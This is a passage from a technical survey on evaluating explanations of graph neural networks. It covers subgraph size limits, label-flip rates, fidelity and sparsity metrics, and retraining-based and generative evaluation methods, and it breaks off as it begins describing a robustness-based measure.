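A fixed number K makes all explanations the same size, which makes them easier to compare, but it forces the explainer to return K edges even when the network uses two or 20. It also matters whether K counts nodes or edges, because the two give different subgraphs. A house motif, for example, has five nodes and six edges. Ying and colleagues describe their limit first as a maximum number of nodes and then as a number of edges.

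Keeping a fixed share of the edges accounts for the size of the graph, but not for the size of the explanation. A 10% share leaves about 111 edges in an average BA-Shapes receptive field and two in an average Tree-Cycles one, although both motifs have six edges. Keeping six edges would require a share of 0.5% for BA-Shapes and 32% for Tree-Cycles.

After the cut, an experimenter can still feed the surviving edges to the network in two ways. Hard masking gives each edge full weight, while soft masking keeps its fractional score. *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark of power-grid graphs, uses the evaluation framework GraphFramEx, which offers both options. A good result with soft masking is weak evidence for the quality of an explanation drawn with whole edges.

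None of these rules works well if the scores are almost equal. *BAGEL* points out that a uniform mask can score well on faithfulness measures because it amounts to using the complete input. Some published masks are close to uniform. Funke and colleagues measure the size of an explanation by the entropy of its scores, scaled to sum to 1. The maximum entropy for $n$ scores is the natural logarithm $\log n$, reached when they are all equal. GNNExplainer's feature masks had entropies of 7.27, 8.21 and 6.21 on the citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. These datasets have 1,433, 3,703 and 500 features, so the maximum entropies are 7.27, 8.22 and 6.21, and the scores were practically equal. Small differences between them could still rank the right features first, but nothing in the scores indicates where to cut. Ying and colleagues kept five features on every dataset.

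### How often the label flips

Himmelhuber and colleagues ran the GNN on GNNExplainer's final subgraphs, which the original procedure doesn't do. With six edges, the label flipped for 66% of top nodes in BA-Shapes. They also report overall flip rates on BA-Shapes of 19% for GNNExplainer, 18% for PGExplainer and 39% for CF-GNNExplainer, but don't give K for these figures.

The overall rate hides how uneven GNNExplainer's failures are. If the 19% refers to the 400 house nodes and also uses six edges, there were about 76 flips, and roughly 53 of them were among the 80 top nodes. The rate for shoulders and bottom nodes would then be only about 7%. (If it refers to all 700 nodes, the rate for nodes other than tops is about 13%.)

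The cut may not be the only cause of the flips among top nodes. This GCN's predictions for them were uncertain even with the full receptive field, and a small change in the input is enough to flip an uncertain prediction. When the input was the exact house, its predictions were also less certain for top nodes than for the other house nodes. The natural baseline, which Himmelhuber and colleagues don't report, is the flip rate for the house itself. If the house flips the label of half the top nodes, even an explainer that always finds the house will have a flip rate of 50% on them.

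Lin, Lan and Li (2021), in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, had measured much the same thing from the other side, as the share of predictions that come out right on the final subgraph. (They call it "explanation accuracy", adding yet another meaning to that word.) They introduced Gem, an explainer that deletes edges one at a time, records how much the GNN's error grows, and trains a network to predict these effects. Their results in per cent for different values of K were:

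| Dataset and explainer | K = 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes, GNNExplainer | 82.4 | 88.2 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 94.1 | – |
| BA-Shapes, PGExplainer | 71.9 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 93.3 | 94.1 | – |
| BA-Shapes, Gem | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 99.3 | – |
| Tree-Cycles, GNNExplainer | – | 14.3 | 46.8 | 74.6 | 91.4 | 96.1 |
| Tree-Cycles, PGExplainer | – | 94.4 | 80.6 | 77.0 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
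| Tree-Cycles, Gem | – | 86.1 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 93.9 | 95.4 |

With six-edge subgraphs on BA-Shapes, GNNExplainer failed for about 12% of nodes and PGExplainer for 9%. These rates are little more than half those in Himmelhuber and colleagues' study. The flip rate evidently depends on the trained GNN, the choice of nodes and perhaps K, as well as the explainer.

On Tree-Cycles, GNNExplainer lost 86% of the predictions with six edges, the size of the cycle, but only 4% with ten. Six edges can be enough, since PGExplainer kept 94% of the predictions with that many. The losses therefore came from GNNExplainer's mask, and raising K to ten hid the problem. The average receptive field in Tree-Cycles has only 19 edges, so ten edges is more than half of it.

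Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *GANExplainer*, explicitly defining the score as the fraction of test cases where the GNN predicts the same class for the explanation as for the original graph. GNNExplainer scored 20% on Tree-Cycles with six edges and 94% with ten, which agrees well with the earlier result. Gem's result agrees only roughly, at 74% with six edges compared with 86% earlier. All the Tree-Cycles scores in *GANExplainer* are multiples of 1/35, so the test set probably had 35 nodes, and each node counts for almost three percentage points.

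Label flips are also common on real molecules. On NCI1, a set of compounds tested against cancer cells, Li and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's subgraphs preserved 69% of predictions when limited to 15 edges and 80% when limited to 30. The average compound has about 32 bonds, so a limit of 30 removes little or nothing from many of them, yet a fifth of the predictions still changed. Perhaps most of these flips came from the largest compounds, which lose the most edges, or perhaps the GNN's predictions depend on nearly the whole molecule. Flip rates by molecule size would help distinguish these explanations.

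### Whether the test is fair to CF-GNNExplainer

CF-GNNExplainer had the worst flip rate in Himmelhuber and colleagues' comparison, but it is designed to find edges whose deletion changes the prediction. If the network receives the graph that remains after the deletion, a flip means that the explainer succeeded. If the network receives only the deleted edges, about 2.4 on average in BA-Shapes, the flip rate measures whether those edges are enough to produce the same prediction, which CF-GNNExplainer isn't designed to ensure.

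The 39% figure may even be inverted. Lucic and colleagues report a "fidelity" of 0.39 for CF-GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes, meaning that the prediction stayed the same for 39% of nodes, and lower is better on this measure. If Himmelhuber and colleagues took their figure from there, CF-GNNExplainer flipped the label for the other 61% of nodes, as intended. They don't explain how they got the figure, so the match could be a coincidence. In either case, the figure shouldn't count against CF-GNNExplainer in a comparison with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer.

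CF-GNNExplainer keeps the smallest set of deletions it finds that changes the prediction, so it doesn't need a preset size, although they also list it among the methods that do. A fair test would delete the edges in each explanation, count how often the predicted label changes, and report the number of deleted edges.

### How the size of the motif leaks into K

Ying and colleagues set K to the size of the reference explanation for synthetic data and to 10 for real data, which had no reference. They say prior knowledge about the dataset informed these choices. Himmelhuber and colleagues object that setting K to the reference size leaks information, because a user explaining a real prediction doesn't know how many edges the correct explanation has.

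The leak can make a big difference to the final subgraph. Suppose an explainer ranks the six house edges above all others. With K = 6, it returns exactly the house. With K = 3, it returns half the house, and with K = 10, four of the ten edges are wrong. The ranking is perfect each time, so whether the subgraph matches the house depends on the experimenter knowing how many edges the house has. Metrics that use the whole ranking, such as ROC AUC and average precision, don't have this problem.

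The leak does little harm to a comparison if every explainer is given the same K, but the comparison becomes unfair when some explainers determine their own subgraph size. Funke and colleagues, for instance, cut the masks of competing methods to five nodes, the size of the house, while ZORRO had to determine its own subgraph size, which favoured its competitors. The leak is also misleading when a paper presents the final subgraphs as examples of what users would see.

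A limit chosen for real data isn't necessarily neutral either. Ying and colleagues report finding several patterns in mutagenic molecules, including a carbon ring with a nitro group. This pattern has nine bonds (six in the ring, one attaching the group and two within the group), so their limit of ten edges suits it well. The match may be luck, since they used the same limit for discussion threads on Reddit.

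Later papers have kept the practice. Lin and colleagues started from the size of the motif but tried several values around it. *GInX-Eval* (2023), which tests explanations by retraining the GNN, compares methods at the share of edges closest to the average size of the reference explanations. For BBBP, a dataset of molecules, it uses an arbitrary share of 0.3.

### What a larger K does to recall and precision

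Himmelhuber and colleagues measured GNNExplainer's recall with six edges and with 20 to show how much the choice of K matters. Their table reports only recall, although its caption also mentions precision. Precision can be calculated from recall because both motifs have six edges. For a 20-edge subgraph, precision is 6/20 = 0.30 times recall, so it cannot exceed 0.30. For a six-edge subgraph, recall, precision and F1 are equal.

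| Node class | Recall, precision and F1, K = 6 | Recall, K = 20 | Precision, K = 20 | F1, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Shoulder | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Bottom | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Cycle | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The larger subgraph has much higher recall but lower F1 for every class. For top nodes, about two of the 14 extra edges are house edges and the other 12 are wrong. The two correct edges raise recall and the 12 wrong ones don't lower it, so choosing K by recall would mean keeping every edge.

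That is close to what happened with the cycle nodes. An average Tree-Cycles receptive field has about 19 edges, so a limit of 20 often cuts nothing, and a recall of 0.97 is almost no evidence of the explainer's quality. The precision in the last row is also approximate, because many subgraphs will have had fewer than 20 edges. In BA-Shapes, 20 edges are less than 2% of the average receptive field, so a recall of 0.75 to 0.98 there means that GNNExplainer puts most of the house near the top of its ranking, though usually with a dozen or more other edges mixed in.

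### Choosing the size without the answer

The simplest remedy for label flips is to run the GNN on the final subgraph and reject it if the class has changed. Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest moving on to the next-best explanation in that case. They don't define "next-best", but the obvious method is to add edges in order of their scores until the GNN predicts the original class again. In the example with the threshold of 6.5, adding a seventh edge is enough. Each attempt takes only one run of the GNN, whereas GNNExplainer needs many to optimise its mask.

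Passing this check can mean very little, though. For example, the network that classifies BA-2Motifs graphs by counting edges predicts "cycle" for any graph with fewer than 26 edges, so every subgraph of a cycle graph passes, even one with no edges. For a house graph, only the complete set of 26 edges passes. Experimenters should therefore also run the check on an empty subgraph and on random subgraphs of the same size as the explanation.

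A subgraph that preserves the prediction can also stop doing so when edges are added. On Tree-Cycles, PGExplainer preserved 94% of predictions with six edges, 77% with eight and 89% with ten. Perhaps the seventh and eighth edges attach a piece of the tree to the ring, changing the neighbour counts. If the original class appears at one size and disappears at the next, the explanation is fragile, and it would be better to look for a size from which the class persists as several more edges are added.

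If an explainer rejects every subgraph that flips the label, its flip rate is zero by construction and isn't evidence of quality. A paper would then have to report how large the accepted subgraphs are and how often the search failed.

To fix the leak, Himmelhuber and colleagues propose choosing K by a grid search on a test set, trying a range of values and keeping the best. But if the same cases are used to choose K and to report the result, the result will be too good, because the search picks whichever value happened to suit those cases. The search should use separate validation cases. It would be safer to split BA-Shapes by house than by node, since the five nodes of a house share the same reference explanation.

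They also leave open what the search should optimise. A search that maximises agreement with the reference will tend to choose the size of the motif, so the reference again leaks into the choice of K. One that maximises the share of preserved predictions will tend to choose the largest K available. A workable rule is to take the smallest K that preserves, say, 90% of predictions. As an illustration, applying this rule to the results of Lin and colleagues gives seven edges for GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes, six for PGExplainer and five for Gem. On Tree-Cycles it gives nine, six and eight. The rule does not use a reference explanation, so a user could apply it in the same way to real data.

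A single K for a whole dataset may still be wrong for many of its graphs. *EiG-Search* (2024) argues that an explainer should determine the subgraph's size separately for each graph, and suggests using the change in the GNN's prediction. This doesn't require knowing the correct explanation, because the network's output is available for any prediction being explained. However, the same change in prediction then can't serve as an independent test of the explanation.

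It is better to compare explainers at several values of K than at one. In Lin and colleagues' results on BA-Shapes, GNNExplainer beats PGExplainer by more than ten points with five edges but loses to it with six. On Tree-Cycles, PGExplainer is 80 points ahead with six edges but nine points behind with nine edges. A paper that reported only one K could name either method as the winner, depending on the K it chose. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) compares explanations only when they remove the same share of edges, and does so at a range of sizes.

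Longa and colleagues condense such a curve into one number. They cut each mask at 99 evenly spaced scores, from 0.01 to 0.99, run the GNN on each resulting subgraph, and average the change in predicted probability. This avoids an arbitrary cut, but it averages over scores rather than subgraph sizes. If a mask gives six edges a score of 1 and all others 0.005, all 99 cuts produce the same six-edge subgraph. If the scores are evenly spread, the cuts produce subgraphs of many sizes, most of them far larger than anyone would look at. Two explainers with identical rankings can therefore get different results. A curve over K avoids this problem and lets readers see the results at the sizes they care about.

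### Hard masks and their settings

An explainer that uses hard masks from the start doesn't have to convert fractional scores into a choice of edges, but the user still influences the size of its explanations. With ZORRO, the user sets the reliability at which the search stops, and with SubgraphX, the user sets the maximum size of the subgraph.

ZORRO's stopping level is easier to justify than K because it sets how reliable the explanation should be, and the size follows from that. On Cora with a GCN, a level of 85% gave explanations of about four nodes and a level of 98% gave about five, judging by their entropies.

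Even a hard mask can change the predicted label if the check treats the missing parts differently from the search. Funke and colleagues also tested their explanations with zeros in place of the unselected values. At the 85% level, ZORRO preserved all of the GCN's predictions on Cora and CiteSeer, but only 83% and 77% of GIN's. Using the 98% level raised GIN's figures to 90% and 91%. On the same test, PGExplainer preserved only 34% to 62% of predictions across four architectures and three datasets.

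ZORRO also keeps all edges in place and replaces only node features. Its output is a set of nodes and features rather than a subgraph that could stand alone. Nodes in BA-Shapes have no features to mask, so Funke and colleagues used BA-Community instead. For a GNN that relies mainly on the shape of the graph, SubgraphX is more suitable than ZORRO if its running time is acceptable.

### Showing the subgraph to a person

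Cutting the edge scores can leave edges scattered over the graph, and people find a connected subgraph easier to read. In node classification, keeping only the connected component that contains the explained node doesn't change that node's prediction, because messages can't reach it from other components.

In graph classification, the network pools all nodes, so disconnected pieces of the graph can matter. Ying and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest connected component in fields such as chemistry, where the explanation should be a single functional group. This rule can discard needed evidence. Suppose an explainer correctly returns the grid and the house for a GridHouse graph that contains both, but not the path between them. The largest component is then the grid, which on its own is evidence for the other class. Lin and colleagues require connected explanations for mutagenic molecules,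 but not for graphs of cells in tissue samples, where the relevant cells may lie apart. The check for label flips has to come after any components are removed, because removing them can flip the label.

The next choice is whether to show the scores. *GraphXAIN* (2024), which has a language model write a text about a GNN's prediction from GNNExplainer's output, draws edges with higher scores in a darker shade. It limits the subgraph to seven nodes and the feature list to seven entries, citing George Miller's 1956 paper on how many items people can take in at once. Because this limit is based on the reader rather than the network, it leaves room for a house but not for a 3-by-3 grid, which has nine nodes. If the cut changes the GNN's predicted label, a fluent text about the remaining nodes would make the error harder to notice.

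Shading gives more information than plain edges, but it can suggest more precision than the scores have. A reader may think an edge with a score of 0.8 is twice as important as one with 0.4, but nothing in GNNExplainer's objective supports that. Funke and colleagues say that people find soft masks hard to understand and prefer hard ones. They cite earlier work for this, as their own experiments measure only the explanations and the network's predictions. Lucic and colleagues leave a user study of CF-GNNExplainer to future work and urge researchers to design such studies with specialists in human-computer interaction.

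Lin and colleagues draw molecules with the selected bonds in black and the discarded ones in grey. Under each subgraph, they print the GNN's predicted probability of "mutagenic" when its input is only that subgraph, so readers can immediately tell whether the explanation still supports the prediction, and how strongly. Other papers could easily do the same.

If no small subgraph preserves the label, the display should show this, along with the smallest size that worked. Cutting the explanation to six or ten edges would hide a useful fact about the network. For the network that counts edges in BA-2Motifs, the correct display for a house graph is all 26 edges, with a note that removing any one of them changes the prediction.

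## Measuring fidelity when no reference explanation exists

Most real graphs have no planted motif or expert annotation to score an explanation against, but an experimenter can still test the explanation by changing the graph and rerunning the trained GNN. If the explanation contains what the prediction depended on, deleting it from the graph should change the prediction, and keeping only the explanation should preserve the prediction. Fid+ measures how much the prediction changes in the first test, and Fid− measures how much it changes in the second.

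### Fid+ and Fid−

Let $G_i$ be one of $N$ graphs, $S_i$ its explanation, $G_i \setminus S_i$ the graph without the explanation, and $\hat{y}(\cdot)$ the class that the GNN predicts. In the label form that Amara and colleagues use for explaining a model,

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}(G_i \setminus S_i) \neq \hat{y}(G_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}(S_i) \neq \hat{y}(G_i)\big)$$

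where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Fid+ is the share of predictions that change when the experimenter removes the explanation, so a value near 1 means that the explanations are necessary. Fid− is the share that change when the network receives only the explanation, so a value near 0 means that the explanations are sufficient. The label-flip rate of a final subgraph is the same thing as Fid−. GNNExplainer's flip rate of 66% for top nodes in BA-Shapes, for example, is a Fid− of 0.66.

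The probability form replaces the yes-or-no comparison with the drop in the probability of the graph's class $y_i$. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, write it as

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(p(y_i \mid G_i) - p(y_i \mid G_i \setminus S_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(p(y_i \mid G_i) - p(y_i \mid S_i)\big)$$

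The probability and label forms of fidelity can disagree. Suppose a network with two classes gives "house" a probability of 0.95 on the full graph, 0.60 without the explanation and 0.45 on the explanation alone. In probability form, Fid+ is 0.35 and Fid− is 0.50. In label form, Fid+ is 0 because the network still predicts "house" without the explanation, and Fid− is 1 because it predicts the other class on the explanation alone.

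Papers also differ in smaller ways that change the scores. Zheng and colleagues keep the sign of each difference, so a drop of 0.3 on one graph and a rise of 0.3 on another average to zero. *GInX-Eval* takes absolute values, which would give an average of 0.3. Amara and colleagues offer a second version of the label form that compares predictions with the true label instead of the original prediction. It suits users who want to learn about the data, but it can miss changes in the model's behaviour. For example, if removing the explanation moves a graph from one wrong class to another, this version records no change.

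Metric names are also unreliable, so it is safer to go by the formula. The appendix of *GInX-Eval* swaps two headings, putting the formulas for keeping only the explanation under "Remove" and those for removing it under "Keep", although the accompanying text is correct. The paper's "faithfulness" score is 1 − Fid−, so higher is better. The "fidelity" of 0.39 that Lucic and colleagues report for CF-GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes is the share of predictions that did not change, so it corresponds to a Fid+ of 0.61.

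### Sparsity and the characterization score

An explainer can get a perfect Fid− by returning the whole graph. Fid+ will usually be high as well, because the network then has no edges left to work with. Fidelity therefore means little without the size of the explanation, which many papers report as sparsity, the share of edges that the explanation leaves out:

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{|S|}{|G|}$$

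Here $|S|$ and $|G|$ are the numbers of edges in the explanation and the graph. For the six-edge house in a 26-edge BA-2Motifs graph, sparsity is 1 − 6/26 = 0.77. Some papers instead define sparsity as the share of edges kept, which would be 0.23. *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues, 2024) uses this second meaning and notes that others use the first. *GInX-Eval* uses both meanings. It lists a sparsity of 0.216 for the motifs in BA-2Motifs, which is the share kept, but describes a mask with high sparsity as one with many zeros.

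Amara and colleagues combine Fid+ and Fid− into a characterization score, the weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−:

$$\text{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\mathrm{Fid}^{+}} + \dfrac{w_-}{1-\mathrm{Fid}^{-}}}$$

The weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ add up to 1. With equal weights, a Fid+ of 0.6 and a Fid− of 0.2 give

$$\frac{1}{0.5/0.6 + 0.5/0.8} = \frac{1}{0.833 + 0.625} \approx 0.69$$

This is close to the ordinary average of 0.6 and 0.8, which is 0.70. The two means differ more when one term is low. If Fid+ is 0.1 and Fid− is 0, the ordinary average is 0.55 but the characterization score is only 0.18. Similarly, F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high.

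The score suits users who want explanations that are both necessary and sufficient. It is unfair to explainers designed for only one property, such as CF-GNNExplainer, and it can penalise a correct explanation when the evidence is redundant. If either of two motifs is enough for the prediction, an explanation that contains only one of them has a Fid+ of 0, and therefore a score of 0.

Because the score combines two averages, it also doesn't show how many individual explanations are both necessary and sufficient. If half of the explanations are both and the other half are neither, Fid+ and Fid− are both 0.5, and so is the score. The score is also 0.5 if half are only necessary and the other half are only sufficient, although no explanation is then both. A paper that uses the label form could report the share of explanations that are both necessary and sufficient.

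### Why a changed prediction may mean little

Both measures rely on the network's predictions for graphs with many edges removed, which are usually unlike anything in its training data. In mutagenicity data, for instance, the NO₂ group has two bonds, and a two-bond fragment on its own looks nothing like the training molecules. Predictions for such out-of-distribution graphs can be more or less arbitrary, so a prediction may change because the deleted edges were important or just because the remaining graph is unusual.

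Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation*, trained a GNN to tell graphs with cliques (groups of nodes that are all joined to one another) from graphs with cycles. They explained its predictions by occlusion, which deletes one edge at a time and records how much the output changes. In one graph, the edge with the largest effect was outside the clique. Deleting it split the graph in two, but they had trained the network only on connected graphs. They conclude that the disconnection probably caused the large change in output, and argue that explanations should only use graphs that resemble the training data.

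The same problem can make a correct explanation look worse than a poor one. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a graph that a GNN correctly classified as containing a house. The GNN gave that class a probability of 0.21 when it received only the house, but 0.70 when it received another subgraph with less of the relevant information. Averaged over the dataset, the probability of the right class fell from 0.958 for full graphs to 0.438 for the motifs alone.

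Zheng and colleagues construct a case where the effect can be calculated exactly. A random graph contains a large ring with probability $q$, and a classifier predicts "ring" only if it detects the ring and the graph has at least about half the usual number of edges. The classifier is almost never wrong on normal graphs, and the ring is the right explanation. Deleting the ring changes every "ring" prediction, so Fid+ is $q$. But keeping only the ring also changes every "ring" prediction, because the ring alone has too few edges, so Fid− is also $q$. The difference Fid+ − Fid−, which some papers use as an overall score, is therefore 0 for a perfect explanation.

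*GInX-Eval* tests for the problem with a deliberately inverted ranking. In its BA-HouseGrid dataset, each graph contains either a house or a grid, and this motif makes up about 6.5% of the edges. The inverted ranking puts all other edges first, so deleting the top 90% leaves the motif intact. Accuracy still fell, although it would have stayed the same if it measured only the loss of useful information. When the experimenters continued training the network on the reduced graphs, the inverted ranking no longer lowered accuracy, but deleting the motif still lowered it sharply. The same test on MUTAG gave a similar result.

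This shows that the deleted edges weren't needed to solve the task, but it doesn't quite show that the original network lost accuracy only because the altered graphs were unfamiliar. A network that relied partly on the number of edges would also have lost accuracy, and the supposedly uninformative edges would have mattered to its predictions. Further training would hide this reliance by making the network use the motif instead. An accuracy drop under an inverted ranking is therefore a good reason to distrust Fid+ and Fid−, but a look-alike test, such as Wang and Shen's, is still needed to find out whether the network uses the motif.

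### Retraining on the reduced graphs

If the trouble is that the network has never seen reduced graphs, an obvious remedy is to train it on some. *GInX-Eval* does this as follows:

1. Run the explainer on every graph and rank the edges.
2. Delete the top 10% of the ranked edges from all training and test graphs.
3. Fine-tune the original GNN, meaning continue its training, on the reduced training graphs.
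4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. The GInX score is 1 minus this accuracy.
5. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%.

A high GInX score means the network could not recover the lost information from the remaining edges. A second score, EdgeRank, adds up the increases in the GInX score and gives more weight to early ones. An increase of 0.5 over the first 10% of edges adds 0.5 to EdgeRank, while the same increase between 80% and 90% adds only 0.1.

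On most of the six datasets, GradCAM, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion, RCExplainer and PGExplainer did no better than a random ranking. But on four of the five datasets with a reference explanation, the random ranking lowered accuracy about as much as the reference itself. This is expected, because random deletion quickly destroys small motifs. If each edge has a 30% chance of being deleted, a six-edge house survives intact only 0.7⁶ = 12% of the time. When random deletion lowers accuracy nearly as much as deleting the reference explanation, the test can't separate good explainers from mediocre ones, though it can expose those that mark useless edges.

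The method also requires a lot of computation. Comparing the twelve explainers and three baselines in *GInX-Eval* at nine levels of deletion takes 135 rounds of fine-tuning for each dataset and architecture. The paper therefore recommends the method for validating other metrics and reference explanations rather than for routine use.

Rezaei and colleagues instead train a network from scratch on part of each graph and test it on complete graphs. The training graphs contain only the edges the explainer ranks as most important in one version, RoMie, and only those it ranks as least important in the other, RoLie. A good explainer should give high accuracy with few edges in RoMie and low accuracy with few edges in RoLie. The test graphs stay complete because deleting edges can itself create patterns that reveal the class, and a network tested on reduced graphs could exploit them.

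However, training on fragments and testing on whole graphs brings back the mismatch that retraining was supposed to remove. Rezaei and colleagues reply that they draw conclusions only when the new network succeeds. If it classifies complete graphs well, the edges it trained on must have been informative, whereas a failure could be due to the edges, the training or the mismatch. Their results on MUTAG, which has two classes, show why this caution is necessary. With very few edges, accuracy was 65% if they kept isolated atoms in the training graphs and 17% if they removed them. Guessing would give about 50%, so the network with 17% accuracy has learned something that is systematically wrong for complete molecules.

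In most of their experiments, GNNExplainer performed about as well as random edge scores. *GInX-Eval* rates GNNExplainer more highly, but found it competitive with a random ranking that was hard to beat, so the findings are compatible. PGExplainer did well with a GCN on BA-2Motifs but missed one of the two motifs with a GIN. On a version of the dataset with a third motif, it did no better than random scores.

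The main objection to retraining is that it produces a different network from the one being explained. Suppose the original GNN recognises a house by its triangle, and the explainer correctly returns the triangle. After the triangle is deleted, a retrained GNN can learn to recognise the square's remaining edges, so accuracy stays high and the correct explanation scores poorly. An explainer that returned the whole house would score much better, even though the original network did not use the rest of it.

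Retraining measures how much a particular kind of network can learn from the selected edges, which may differ from how much the original network used them. Rezaei and colleagues took GradCAM's explanations of a GIN on BA-2Motifs and trained a new GIN and a GCN on the selected edges. With 30% of the edges, the two networks differed greatly in accuracy. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that the GCN used features in those edges that the GIN did not.

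*GInX-Eval* argues that fine-tuning is needed to separate the effect of losing informative edges from the effect of the shift in the data. Fine-tuning also starts from the original weights, so the new network may resemble the original more closely than one trained from scratch. But the more fine-tuning changes the network's behaviour, the less we can infer from the result about the original predictions. This matters less if the aim is to check a reference explanation. If a network can't learn the task without the planted motif, the motif contains information that the task requires, whatever the original network used.

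### Removing only part of the graph

Zheng and colleagues leave the network alone and make smaller changes to the graph. They replace Fid+ and Fid− with

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid G) - p(y \mid G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid G) - p(y \mid S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S))\big]$$

where $E_{\alpha}$ selects each edge at random with probability $\alpha$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over graphs and random selections. To calculate the new Fid+, the experimenter deletes a random share $\alpha_1$ of the explanation's edges, runs the network, and averages the drop in probability over 50 repetitions. For the new Fid−, the experimenter keeps the whole explanation and a random share $\alpha_2$ of the other edges.

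Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the original measures. Both measures are zero when $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, because the graph doesn't change. Zheng and colleagues use $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, so the network always receives a nearly intact graph.

To test the measures, they damaged reference explanations by deleting between 0% and 90% of the correct edges and adding varying numbers of wrong ones. They then calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the amount of damage. Fid+ should fall as the damage grows, giving a correlation of −1, and Fid− should rise, giving +1.

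| Network and dataset | Fid+ | New Fid+ | Fid− | New Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |

The improvement for the GCN is large. However, the coefficients compare averages at only six levels of deletion, so a perfect score requires just six numbers in the right order. The GIN's results on the three other datasets, which the table omits, were also close to perfect with the new measures. The new measures take moderately longer to run, about 4 to 17 times as long as the original ones.

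The last row shows that on Tree-Grid, both the old and new measures rank the GIN's explanations in almost exactly the reverse of the reference order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN, which was designed for graph classification, generalises poorly on this dataset, but its test accuracy was 0.97, higher than the GCN's 0.94. This GIN may not use the grid, in which case the measures could be right and the reference wrong. Zheng and colleagues infer from the networks' high accuracy that they use the motifs, but that inference fails for some networks on BA-2Motifs.

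Small changes also weaken the test. If an explanation has six edges and the experimenter deletes each with a probability of 0.1, no edge is deleted in 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of repetitions. In most of the rest, only one edge is missing. The new Fid+ therefore measures sensitivity to losing about one edge, which may have no effect if the motif is redundant. The new Fid− no longer tests whether the explanation is enough on its own, since 90% of the other edges are still there.

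Averaging partly answers this objection, because even a small effect becomes visible over enough repetitions. In one BA-2Motifs graph, the original Fid+ was −0.012 for the true motif and −0.010 for an explanation without any relevant information. The new measure gave 0.169 and 0.009. But larger explanations still have an advantage, because ten per cent of the edges is six on average in a 60-edge explanation and less than one in a six-edge explanation. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, like the originals, favour an explanation that includes the entire graph.

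F-Fidelity, proposed in 2025, combines fine-tuning with partial removal. The combination makes sense because a network trained on incomplete graphs can handle larger deletions, and smaller deletions require less fine-tuning. If the deletions during fine-tuning are random, one fine-tuned network can also be used to evaluate every explainer. This takes much less computation than the separate rounds in *GInX-Eval* and prevents the network from learning cues that one explainer's deletions create. However, the fine-tuned network still differs from the original. An experimenter can check whether the two give the same predictions on complete graphs, but agreement wouldn't prove that they rely on the same edges.

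### Generating replacement graphs

Wu and colleagues fill in the missing part of the graph instead of leaving it out. They train a generative model on the dataset to produce complete graphs that contain a given explanation and resemble the training data. They then run the original GNN on a sample of these graphs and average the probability it assigns to the class being explained. They derive the method from causal inference, treating the generated graph as an intermediate step between the explanation and the prediction. In one example, a GNN had classified a sentence, represented as a graph of words, as negative. The explanation included the word "weak". The GNN gave the negative class a probability of 0.385 on the explanation alone and an average of 0.913 over 50 generated graphs.

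The ranking of six explainers by this score agreed much better with their ranking by precision against the reference explanations. The rank correlation rose from 0.011 to 0.943 on a synthetic dataset of trees with motifs, and from −0.142 to 0.943 on images of digits converted to graphs. The agreement remained weak for single explanations. The correlation for GNNExplainer on the digits rose only from −0.11 to 0.17.

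In the synthetic dataset, the generated graphs also recovered only about a third of the probability lost by isolating the motifs. The average probability of the right class was 0.438 for motifs alone, 0.603 with generated surroundings and 0.958 for the original graphs. Wu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the generator learning from limited data and being able to place edges only between nodes already in the explanation.

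Even a perfect generator can make a wrong explanation look faithful, because it reproduces real correlations in the data. Fang, Liu and colleagues, in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, give an example from mutagenicity data, where chlorine tends to occur together with the amino group NH₂. If an explanation wrongly consists of a carbon-chlorine bond, the generator is likely to add an amino group, which makes the GNN predict "mutagenic". The explanation is then credited with the amino group's effect. The only way to avoid this is to generate surroundings that are plausible but don't favour the class, and for some explanations there may be few such graphs.

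### Perturbing everything except the explanation

Fang and colleagues propose a method that keeps the original surroundings but shakes them. Their measure, OOD-resistant Adversarial Robustness (OAR), takes its idea from research on attacks that fool neural networks with small changes. If an explanation contains everything relevant, changes elsewhere should hardly affect the prediction. The steps are:

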